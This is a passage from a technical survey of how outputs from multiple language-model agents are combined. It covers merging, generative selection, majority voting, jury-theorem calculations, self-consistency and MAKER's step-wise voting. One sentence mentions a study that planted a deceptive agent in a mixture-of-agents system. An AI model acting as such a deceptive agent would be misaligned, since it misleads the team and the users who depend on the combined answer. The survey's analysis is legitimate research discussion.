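| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 40% | 48% | 40% |

GPT-5.2, which had the best single agent, gained least from teamwork. Its best team added 3 percentage points, compared with 14 for each Gemini model. But the regression predicted that hybrid teams would do best for all three models, and they did best for none. The study's reported 87% accuracy in picking the best arrangement was measured on held-out configurations from benchmarks already used to fit the regression. For a new model, a developer would do better to run a small comparison than to rely on the regression or the 45% rule.

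### Unchecked merging and the missing vote

The study does provide evidence against joining outputs without a check. Of the four kinds of team, independent teams had the lowest average success on five of the six benchmarks, and on four of those five they did worse than a single agent. On the sixth, command-line work, they succeeded in 63 of 180 attempts and single agents succeeded in 62. Independent teams were also the weakest kind of team for all three newer models, although both Gemini models did slightly better in an independent team than alone.

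It is harder to say how much of the loss came from the merging. An aggregator joined the results of independent teams, but each member also had a much smaller budget than a single agent. The other teams differed from independent teams in even more ways, since they exchanged messages, worked in rounds and usually had an agent in charge.

*Synthesis is not error correction* presents the amplification factors 17.2, 7.8 and 4.4 as a sequence in which stronger verification leaves fewer errors, with the hybrid teams' 5.1 as an exception. The success rates don't follow that order, since decentralized teams had the second-highest amplification (7.8) and the highest average success.

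The note makes a better point when it contrasts the independent arrangement with MAKER, a system that votes on every small step of a long task, and argues that Kim and colleagues merged outputs where they should have voted. It goes too far in saying that none of the tested teams voted, since the study describes the decentralized arrangement as a debate followed by a majority vote. But those agents had read each other's answers before they voted. No arrangement took a vote among answers that agents had reached separately, so neither the 17.2-fold error amplification nor the 37% success rate is evidence against voting.

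A direct test would keep the same three agents and budgets and replace only the joining step with a vote. This would be fairly easy for web research, where the answers are short. Software repair and Minecraft would first need a rule for when two patches, or two sequences of moves, count as the same answer.

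## When merging beats picking one answer

An aggregator that compares the candidate answers before merging them can write an answer better than any of them. A vote or a judge can't, because it only picks one of the existing answers. Joining outputs without comparing them did badly in Kim and colleagues' study.

How often this happens varies between experiments. In some, the merged answer beat even the best candidate, but in another, judges usually preferred a single model's answer to the merged one.

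### Mixed teams and copies of one model

For *LLM-BLENDER*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) collected answers from 11 open models to thousands of instructions. The model that most often gave the best answer did so only 21% of the time, so always using one model would miss many better answers. Their system ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs. A second model, trained to merge answers, then writes a new one from the top three.

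ChatGPT ranked the results, with 1 being the best. The best single model had an average rank of 3.90, the candidate picked as best 3.20 and the merged answer 3.01. Picking accounted for about four fifths of the improvement and merging for the rest. Merging's share may be overstated, because the merging model learned from reference answers written mostly by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT could see those references when it judged.

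Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) dropped the ranking step in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. Their system uses the same six open models in each of two layers before a final merge. Wolf and colleagues later planted a deceptive agent in this kind of layered arrangement. The prompt includes a warning that some of the responses may be biased or incorrect. The system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for the best of the six models. On this benchmark, a GPT-4 judge compares answers to 805 instructions with reference answers, and the scores are adjusted for length.

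Wang and colleagues also had the merging model pick one of the six answers instead of writing a new one. Picking did clearly worse.

In a simpler version with one round of merging, the same six models supplied the candidates, and the final score ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which model merged them. WizardLM, the strongest of the six individually, reached only 52.9% as the merging model, barely above its score when it answered alone.

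In the same simpler version, six different models scored 61.3% and six samples from one model scored 56.7%, which suggested that variety helps. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) then reported the opposite. Merging six samples from WizardLM, a method called Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the team of different models.

Both studies support merging, since every one of these teams scored higher than its best member did alone. They differ on what to merge, and most of that difference comes from which model each study used copies of. Li and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had used copies of a weaker model, and that study's figures support this. The 56.7% matches the result for copies of Qwen1.5-110B, while copies of WizardLM scored 63.8%, which beat the mixed team.

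Li and colleagues also tested three small specialist models on general knowledge, code and mathematics. In each subject, merging copies of the best specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried. But choosing the best specialist requires knowing in advance which model suits the question. When the test combined all three subjects, the best mixture scored 60.0% and copies of the best all-round model scored 59.7%.

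Merging added almost nothing in mathematics. The mathematics specialist scored 69.6% by itself. Merging several of its answers gave 68.4% when a general model did the merging and 69.8% when the specialist did.

Across about 70 mixtures in each subject, merged answers tended to be better when the candidates were more accurate on average and when they were more varied. An increase of one standard deviation in average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points, and the same increase in variety with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8. More variety is therefore worthwhile when it lowers the candidates' average accuracy only slightly. In one test, Li and colleagues merged 30 answers from one model and then added answers from a second. Adding a model of equal ability raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5.

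### The selection-bottleneck model

Maryanskyy and colleagues express this trade-off as a formula. Let M be the average quality of a team's candidates, O the expected quality of its best candidate, and s the selector quality of the aggregator, which is 0 for a random pick and 1 for a perfect selector. The expected quality of the output is then

sO + (1 − s)M.

Suppose the alternative is a single model of quality B, where B lies between M and O. The team does better if sO + (1 − s)M > B. Subtracting M from both sides gives s(O − M) > B − M, so the team is worth using only when s exceeds the threshold

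s* = (B − M) / (O − M).

For example, suppose the single model has a quality of 0.70, and the team's candidates average 0.60, with the best at 0.85. The threshold is then 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. An aggregator with s = 0.3 brings the team to 0.675, which is worse than the single model, and one with s = 0.6 brings it to 0.75, which is better.

A mixed team needs a better selector to beat a stronger single model, which explains much of the dispute over mixed teams. By Li and colleagues' figures, the six models average 37.3% on AlpacaEval. Qwen1.5-110B scores 43.9%, 6.6 points above the average, and WizardLM scores 53.1%, 15.8 points above it. If these scores represent quality, the mixed team needs a selector quality 2.4 times as high to beat WizardLM as to beat Qwen.

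Maryanskyy and colleagues hypothesize instead that Wang and colleagues' extra rounds of merging raised s above the threshold. But the comparison in which Wang and colleagues found that variety helps used only one round, as Li and colleagues' did.

The formula is useful for organizing results, but for any one team it only restates the definition of selector quality, s, so it can't be wrong. It can predict results only if an aggregator's s stays the same when the candidates change.

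The threshold also depends on copies of one model all giving equally good answers, which would leave nothing to gain by choosing among them. Often the answers differ in quality. On Lee and colleagues' expert questions, one model's coverage over eight attempts was about twice its average accuracy. Suppose copies of the single model in the example average 0.70 and their best answer averages 0.80. The mixed team now wins only if 0.60 + 0.25s > 0.70 + 0.10s, which raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.67.

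Maryanskyy and colleagues also assume that merging has a selector quality of about zero, because it blends good candidates with bad ones. Experiments can test this assumption.

### An experiment in which merging lost

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested teams of three agents on 42 tasks, including programming, creative writing, ethics and mathematics. The main team consisted of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its three answers went to a panel of judges, a merging model or a vote in which each agent chose its favourite. Model judges then compared the final output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than Claude Opus alone.

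| Team | Aggregator | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini and the weaker Claude Haiku | Judges pick | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini | Judges pick | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges pick | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini | Vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini | Merging | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original figures are biased towards picking, because the judges who picked the winning candidate also scored it. With independent judges, picking's lead over merging fell from 0.631 to 0.299, and its lead over voting fell from 0.31 to about 0.11. The 53% to 67% drop that Maryanskyy and colleagues report for win rates matches the drop in these leads. The win rate for picking fell from 0.810 to 0.611, or about 25%.

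The independent panel was also rather weak. One of its three judges declared a tie in 99.6% of comparisons, so the figures above exclude it. The other two declared ties in 77% and 50%.

Merging still came last with both sets of judges. However, Claude Sonnet did the merging, and the merged answer was compared with one from Claude Opus, a larger model. Merging therefore replaced a frontier model's text with Sonnet's, whereas picking leaves it unchanged. The experiment can't separate the effect of merging from the effect of having a weaker model write the final answer. Wang and colleagues' results show how large the effect of a weaker writer can be. A fairer test would have Opus merge the candidates.

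Wang and colleagues compared merging answers with having the same model pick one, and merging did better. This contradicts Maryanskyy and colleagues' statement that neither of the earlier studies varied the method of aggregation.

Surprisingly, replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Haiku, a weaker model, raised the team's win rate. The formula allows for this in principle, because adding an agent helps if s times the rise in O is larger than (1 − s) times the fall in M. For example, a weak agent that lowers the average by 0.05 but raises the best candidate by 0.03 helps when s is above 0.625. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a poor candidate also makes the best one easier to recognize. They had not planned this comparison, and the swap changed both the team's strength and its mix of developers, so the finding needs to be replicated.

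### Merging that beat the best candidate

The best evidence for merging comes from *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025), which compares a merging method called Fusion-of-N with best-of-N. In best-of-N, a reward model scores N candidates and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Fusion-of-N gives all the candidates to a large model, with instructions to compare their strengths and weaknesses and then write an answer that keeps the best aspects. In early trials, Khairi and colleagues found that they also had to tell the model to discard the worst parts.

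Khairi and colleagues took five samples from Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model, on open-ended prompts in 11 languages and had the same model merge them. The merged answers had a higher win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro than the reward model's picks in nine of the languages. Merging also did well with candidates from an 8-billion-parameter model, but Command A still did the merging, so some of that gain probably reflects Command A's greater ability.

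For translation, Khairi and colleagues used reference texts to identify the best of the five candidates in each case. Merging beat the reward model's pick in all ten target languages. It also beat the best candidate in German, Russian and Chinese, but the margins were small (0.8 points on an automatic quality score in Chinese). In the other seven languages, always choosing the best candidate would have scored higher than merging.

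A test on geography questions is more persuasive, because the answers could be checked against known facts. Five different models answered, and Command A merged their answers.

| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merging by Command A | 58.6% |
| Reward model's pick | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best single model | 48.9% |
| Command A by itself | 40.5% |

Command A was the least accurate of the five models, but its merged answers were almost ten points more accurate than the best model's, so its own knowledge can't explain the gain.

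Khairi and colleagues then varied the merging model and the candidates. Small models did better when they scored candidates than when they merged them, and merging did better only with larger models. Merging also had a larger advantage when the candidates came from different models. On a sample of general instructions, merging answers from five models gave a win rate of 65.4%, compared with 61.0% for picking one. With five samples from DeepSeek-V3 alone, the win rates were 59.0% for merging and 58.9% for picking.

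This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' advice to merge copies of the best model, but the five models here were all strong, so mixing them reduced quality only slightly. Replacing one of them with a much smaller version lowered the win rate by only 0.4 points. This result is harder to reconcile with the gains from five samples of Command A, although that test used different prompts and a different source of candidates.

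Results on school mathematics were mixed, and merging sometimes did worse than picking one answer. Khairi and colleagues suggest that merging may work less well on tasks with a single correct answer, or that these tasks may need a specially trained merging model.

### Answers with several parts

A small calculation shows why the kind of task matters. Suppose an answer has to make four separate points, and each of three candidates gets each point right with probability 0.6, independently. The average candidate gets 60% of the points right. The best of the three gets about 80% right on average, and no method of picking a single candidate can do better than that.

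A merging model can choose the best version of each point separately. At least one candidate has a given point right with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, so perfect merging would get about 94% of points right. A merging model with selector quality s on single points gets 0.6 + 0.336s of them right, so a moderately good one, with s above about 0.6, would beat the 80% that a perfect selector gets.

Merging has no advantage if the answer is a single number. The answer then has only one part, so perfect selection and perfect recombination both reach 94%. The same is true of a longer answer if each candidate gets either every point right or every point wrong.

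This fits most of the results. A translation or geographical explanation has many parts, and a candidate can get some right and others wrong. Khairi and colleagues traced the wording of merged answers and found that most of it came directly from the candidates, with passages from several models in the same answer. In mathematics, where only the final result counts, Li and colleagues and Khairi and colleagues both found little or no benefit from merging.

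The calculation leaves out the possibility that merged parts are each correct but do not fit together, as when two halves of a computer program store the same data in different formats.

### Training on cases where the majority is wrong

Merging can still help when the answer is a single number, if the merging model recognizes a correct minority answer or finds the mistake in a wrong one. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AggLM to do this, starting from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. AggLM reads eight solutions to a problem and writes its own. Its prompt includes instructions to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas, and a warning that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct.

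Zhao and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They called a set of eight solutions hard if its most common answer was wrong and easy if that answer was right. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones.

This balance improved results on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest for secondary-school students. The model scored 44.9% before training and 50.0% after training on the balanced mixture. Training on hard sets alone raised the score only to 46.1%, probably because the model so rarely found the right answer that it got little reward to learn from. Training on every available set, with 2.7 easy sets for each hard one, gave 46.7%. A model can earn most of the reward in that mixture by copying the majority, so the training does less to teach it anything else.

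The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on four contests, all with eight candidates from Qwen3-1.7B. HMMT is a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

| Contest | Average candidate | Vote | Untrained merging | Trained merging | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
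| HMMT 2025 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 44.3 |

Merging without training did about as well as voting on three contests and worse on the fourth, while trained merging did best on all four. Each contest has only 30 problems, so a four-point lead amounts to little more than one problem, although Zhao and colleagues averaged over many sets of candidates. Trained merging's lead over voting was largest when only a few candidates gave the most common answer. When most candidates agreed, the two methods did equally well.

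The gain doesn't seem to come from the extra training data. When Zhao and colleagues used the same problems to train the model that writes the solutions, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose only from 35.7% to 37.2%. Merging also used fairly few tokens, about 3,200 per merged answer on that contest, compared with 10,600 per original solution. On three of the contests, merging eight solutions beat a vote among sixteen.

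### Whether trained aggregators merge or select

An aggregator that writes a new solution may still take its final answer from one of the candidates. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with a 3-billion-parameter model trained to read five solutions and give a final answer. The model answered 79.2% of a set of competition problems correctly. Its answer was correct and already among the candidates in 75.6% of all cases, and correct and seemingly new in only 3.6%.

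Even that 3.6% overstates the aggregator's ability to produce new answers. Qi and colleagues examined such cases by hand and found that most involved formatting that had prevented the grading program from reading an answer. They concluded that the aggregator is useful mainly for finding the right candidate.

Their prompt, however, told the model to identify one correct answer among the candidates, so it is not surprising that the model picked one. AggLM's prompt invites the model to correct and combine candidates. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, AggLM reached the right answer, 510, although none of the eight candidates was correct. Its written reasoning suggests that it largely worked through the problem again. It wrote that its result differed from the other solutions, expressed doubt, and kept the result. This is more than selection, but it is closer to solving the problem a ninth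 time than to combining the eight candidates.

If trained aggregators mostly select, developers could train a model to select directly. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, using the same small model as Zhao and colleagues. In **generative selection**, a reasoning model reads all the candidates, compares them in writing and returns the number of the one it judges best. The next table gives the selector quality of both trained models on the three contests the studies share, calculated from the reported accuracies.

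| Contest | Trained merging (Zhao and colleagues) | Trained selection (Toshniwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The large gap on AIME 2025 is hard to interpret because the two studies used different sets of candidates. Voting had a selector quality of 0.66 on Toshniwal and colleagues' candidates for that contest and 0.40 on Zhao and colleagues'. Neither method is clearly better for answers of this kind.

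Toshniwal and colleagues point out that selection is easier to train than merging, because a developer can check every candidate once, before training begins, and reuse the verdicts. A merging model writes new answers throughout its training, and each one has to be checked. This matters most for programs, where a check means running tests. Selection also works for programs, while voting doesn't, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. But the gains were smaller on programming problems, where training a selector raised accuracy from 34.7% to 36.8%. A single attempt scored 33.5%, and coverage was 45.6%.

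Merging and generative selection both require one model to read all the candidates, which limits how many a system can use. Qi and colleagues' aggregator got worse when given 20 candidates. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) attributes such problems to long inputs full of distracting material, which are known to make language models do worse. Li and colleagues avoided this limit by merging a few answers at a time and carrying each result into the next merge, which worked at least as well as merging everything at once. Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead ranked the candidates first and merged only the best few.

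## Majority voting and when it corrects errors

In a majority vote, the system counts identical answers and returns the most common one. No model has to read the candidates, so the system can use hundreds of them. Long or confident arguments get no extra weight, but good reasons get no extra weight either. Voting corrects errors only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

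### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of voters, N, choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j), summed over j from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of N. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, this probability rises as voters join and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

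If five voters each err independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when at least three err, which has probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.86%. A merge that keeps every claim from the five answers would contain an error 41% of the time. But on a hard question where each voter errs 60% of the time, the majority errs 68% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

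| Error rate of one voter | Error rate, 5 voters | Error rate, 11 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 16% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |

The theorem has three premises, and language models meet them to different degrees. The voters must all answer the same question, and it must have a definite answer. Multiple-choice tests, arithmetic and short factual questions qualify, but essays and the different parts of a job divided among agents don't.

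Each voter must also be right more than half the time. This applies to every question separately, so a good average score isn't enough. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small, older models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

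Both results can hold because many of the losses are small. If a model picks the right option 10% of the time and prefers a wrong one, voting removes a 10% chance of being right. If it picks the right option 50% of the time and the other three share the rest, voting can add almost 50 points. Random guessing would score 25% on this test, so both models were close to the limit of their knowledge. Stronger models meet the premise more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on five benchmarks. Fewer than half of a model's samples were right on 37% of problems with its reasoning mode off, and on 14% with it on.

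The last premise is that votes are independent. Separate samples from one model on one question are independent, since no sample affects another. But across a set of questions, agents tend to fail on the same ones, so extra voters help less than the table suggests.

### The plurality margin

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote by plurality, meaning that it is the most common answer even if it falls short of a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time but whose wrong answers vary. Suppose there are seven wrong answers and the model gives each of them 10% of the time. A vote among five samples is then right 43% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples is right more than 99% of the time.

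Even with a higher success rate, the correct answer can lose the vote if the errors concentrate on one wrong answer. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes a fact-checking question that GPT-3.5 answered correctly 34% of the time, while giving the same wrong answer 56% of the time. A large enough vote would almost always return that wrong answer.

What matters is therefore the **plurality margin**, Δ, the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most common wrong one. It is 0.2 in the textbook's case and −0.22 in the fact-checking case. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a guarantee for N agents that answer independently and choose among K possible answers. If Δ is positive and N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

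1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

With four options and a margin of 0.2, the condition requires more than 100 agents. Even with 200 agents, the formula guarantees only a 16% chance of success, and it takes about 1,000 to guarantee 99%. Real votes do much better. If the right option has a probability of 40% and the other three have 20% each, about 100 votes are enough to be right 99% of the time. The bound is useful mainly for showing that halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

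When each agent is right more than half the time, Choi and colleagues give a simpler guarantee, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), which doesn't depend on the number of options. For five agents with a 10% error rate, the guarantee is 80%, while the exact figure is 99.1%.

Their experiments fit the idea that voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. Voting over five samples from Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 81% to 99% on arithmetic and from 87% to 94% on school mathematics, where the possible wrong answers are unlimited. On five tests with a fixed set of options, it added between 0.7 and 4.9 percentage points. The pattern was less clear for Llama 3.1 8B, because voting also added almost 14 points on multiple-choice logic questions.

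### Accuracy that rises and then falls

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also states that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples. This is true of easy questions, where the right answer is the most common one, but a real test also contains hard questions, where a wrong answer is the most common and the claim is false.

Chen and colleagues work this out for questions with two possible answers. Let a share α of the questions be easy, with a probability p₁ above one half of a right answer, and let the rest be hard, with a probability p₂ below one half. Going from N votes to N + 2 changes overall accuracy by an amount proportional to

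α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]^M − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]^M, where M = (N + 1)/2.

The left-hand term is the gain on easy questions and the right-hand term is the loss on hard ones. Both shrink as N grows, and the term whose success rate is further from one half shrinks faster. If the success rate is far above one half on easy questions and only slightly below it on hard ones, the gains become negligible first while the losses continue. Suppose 60% of questions have a success rate of 85% and the rest have a success rate of 40%.

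| Number of votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy questions | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on hard questions | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 70% | 71% | 70% | 61% |

Five votes are best here, and 101 votes are worse than one. With ever more votes, accuracy approaches 60%, the share of easy questions. Setting the two terms equal gives the best number of votes directly:

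N* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For this example it comes to 5.2. Accuracy rises and then falls only if p₁ + p₂ is above 1 and the share of easy questions is large enough for accuracy to rise at first. The published theorem reverses the second condition, as its own proof shows, but the formula for the best number of votes is correct. When p₁ + p₂ is below 1, accuracy can instead fall and then rise.

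On 500 fact-checking questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones. A developer who has some questions with known answers can estimate the success rate on each from a few dozen samples, then use those rates to choose the number of votes. But the developer can't use this method to identify which new questions are hard and would be better answered without voting.

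### Self-consistency and later refinements

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022), introduced self-consistency, the method that made voting standard for language models. The system samples several step-by-step solutions from the model, with some randomness, and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The researchers hypothesized that correct solutions are more likely than mistaken ones to agree on the final answer, even when their reasoning differs.

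Majority voting over 40 samples from PaLM-540B raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2-20B, a weak model, gained much less, rising from 4.1% to 7.3%, as would be expected if its most common answer was seldom the right one.

Newer models have less to gain on tests like these because they usually succeed on the first attempt. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains on modern models level off early and that accuracy sometimes declines at high sample counts. It attributes the decline to noise on problems the model had already solved. The jury theorem makes this explanation unlikely, since extra votes help on any two-way question the model usually gets right. The mix of easy and hard questions is a more likely cause.

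Althoubi examined how reasoning affects whether a model repeats the same wrong answer. The Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so the comparison holds everything else about the model fixed. Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 30% to 49%. The increase remained when Althoubi counted only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

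When a reasoning model is wrong, its answers are more likely to agree and win the vote than those of a model that doesn't reason. But it is also wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both kinds of model.

Giving more weight to confident answers has shown little benefit over a plain majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues weighted each answer by the probability the model assigned it and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so a frontier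 model's confidence might be more useful, but these results give little reason to start with weights. Training a model to recognize correct minority answers, as Zhao and colleagues did with AggLM, has produced larger gains.

Agreement between runs can also be used to decide whether to answer at all. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested multi-step agents by running each one three times on every question. A majority vote raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action often led several runs to the same wrong answer. When the system answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy on the questions it answered rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. It answered 54% to 62% of the questions.

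An older study, *Aviary* (2024), found much larger gains from voting among agents. Voting raised a small trained model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two sets of science tasks. The system removed failed and unsure runs before counting votes, which probably explains part of the difference, since a single run has no such protection.

Filtering by agreement works only if agreement goes with accuracy on the task. Bahuguna found that on the GPQA Diamond questions where Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna also tested a rule that stops after eight samples if at least 75% of them agree and otherwise takes a full vote among 64. The rule used 29% to 37% fewer samples than always voting among 64, with almost the same accuracy, but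 it didn't identify the questions on which voting does harm.

### Votes on essays and programs

To count votes, a system must recognize when two answers are the same. For numbers and multiple-choice options, this takes little more than standardizing the format. It is harder for summaries, because two good summaries of the same article may not share a single sentence.

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) groups similar answers instead of counting identical ones. The system scores each pair of candidate answers by the words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases they share. It then splits the candidates into two groups to separate texts that have little in common, and keeps the larger group. It repeats this until no clean split remains, and returns the text that is most similar to the rest of its group. If three of five candidates were word-for-word copies and the others had nothing in common with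 them, the method would give the same result as an ordinary vote.

The next table gives results for a Qwen model with 16 candidates. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Programs that pass the tests | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single candidate | 33.0 | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Pick by similarity (ModeX) | 34.3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
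| Pick by the model's own confidence | 34.3 | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Pick by a reward model | 33.5 | not reported | 82.0% |

Choosing a candidate by similarity beat using a single candidate on all three tasks. But picking the text to which the model assigned the highest average probability did about as well, so it's unclear how much of the gain requires measuring agreement. With only four candidates, ModeX produced a smaller share of working programs (67.1%) than a single attempt did.

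Shared wording is also a poor measure of shared meaning. Choi and Li acknowledge that their method may reject a good answer because it uses different words, and that it can reinforce an error that most candidates share. The method can also group two reports that are identical except for one crucial figure. Because it returns one whole candidate, it loses any correct point that appears only in the others.

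Programs allow a better comparison because a system can run them. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) feed the same inputs to several programs written for one task. If two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, so a system can detect an error without having the correct output. They define **incoherence** as the probability that two independently generated programs disagree on a random input.

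Incoherence is at most twice the error rate. Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their error rates. So if pairs of programs disagree on 30% of inputs, the average error rate is at least 15%.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of programming tasks, with 10 programs per task. Disagreement between programs revealed 69% of the tasks where at least some programs were wrong in one set and 66% in the other, with no false alarms. Increasing the number of programs from 10 to 50 raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. The method misses errors when every program makes the same mistake, such as misreading the specification.

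Disagreement between programs' outputs is a warning sign, but comparing the outputs can also support a vote. A system can group the programs that return the same outputs on every input and pick one from the largest group. The vote compares outputs because two correct programs rarely have the same text. It works less well when a task allows several correct outputs, such as "return any route between these two cities", because correct programs may disagree. It also ignores differences that don't show up in the outputs, such as readability and many security flaws.

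### Disagreement that users can see

Some products show users each agent's answer instead of only the winner. In that case, adding agents makes the majority more reliable and also makes visible disagreement more likely. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, compare the two effects for independent advisers who answer a two-way question and are each right with probability p. They count a panel of N advisers as visibly split when each side has at least two votes. With q = 1 − p, the probability of such a split is

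1 − p^N − N p^(N−1) q − N p q^(N−1) − q^N.

With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split 61% of the time.

As the panel grows, a visible split and a correct majority both become almost certain. The chance of avoiding a split shrinks roughly as p^N, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(pq))^N. These rates are equal when p = 4q, which is an accuracy of 0.8. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split at every panel size. Below it, a split eventually becomes at least as likely, starting at 6 advisers for an accuracy of 0.6, 14 for 0.7 and 32 for 0.75.

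The 0.8 boundary shows that frequent disagreement is normal even among good, independent advisers. A split panel often has a correct majority, so the boundary doesn't mark the point where panels stop working. Sasahara and colleagues did not test how people react to such disagreement.

A user who sees a narrow split should still lower their confidence. With 14 advisers at an accuracy of 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. In this model, if both answers were equally likely beforehand, only the lead matters. A majority that leads by k votes is right with probability

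p^k / (p^k + q^k),

so a vote of 8 to 6 is exactly as convincing as a vote of 2 to 0. This suggests a better way to spend votes, which is to keep sampling until one answer has a sufficient lead.

### MAKER: voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests MAKER, a system that uses this rule, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of 2025 usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed as the number of disks grew. An agent with an error rate of 1% per move makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

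MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent. The agent receives a fixed strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. It doesn't see the rest of the history, so it can't become confused by a long record of earlier moves. The system then does the following for each step:

1. It samples an answer and discards it if the format is wrong or the response is longer than 750 tokens.
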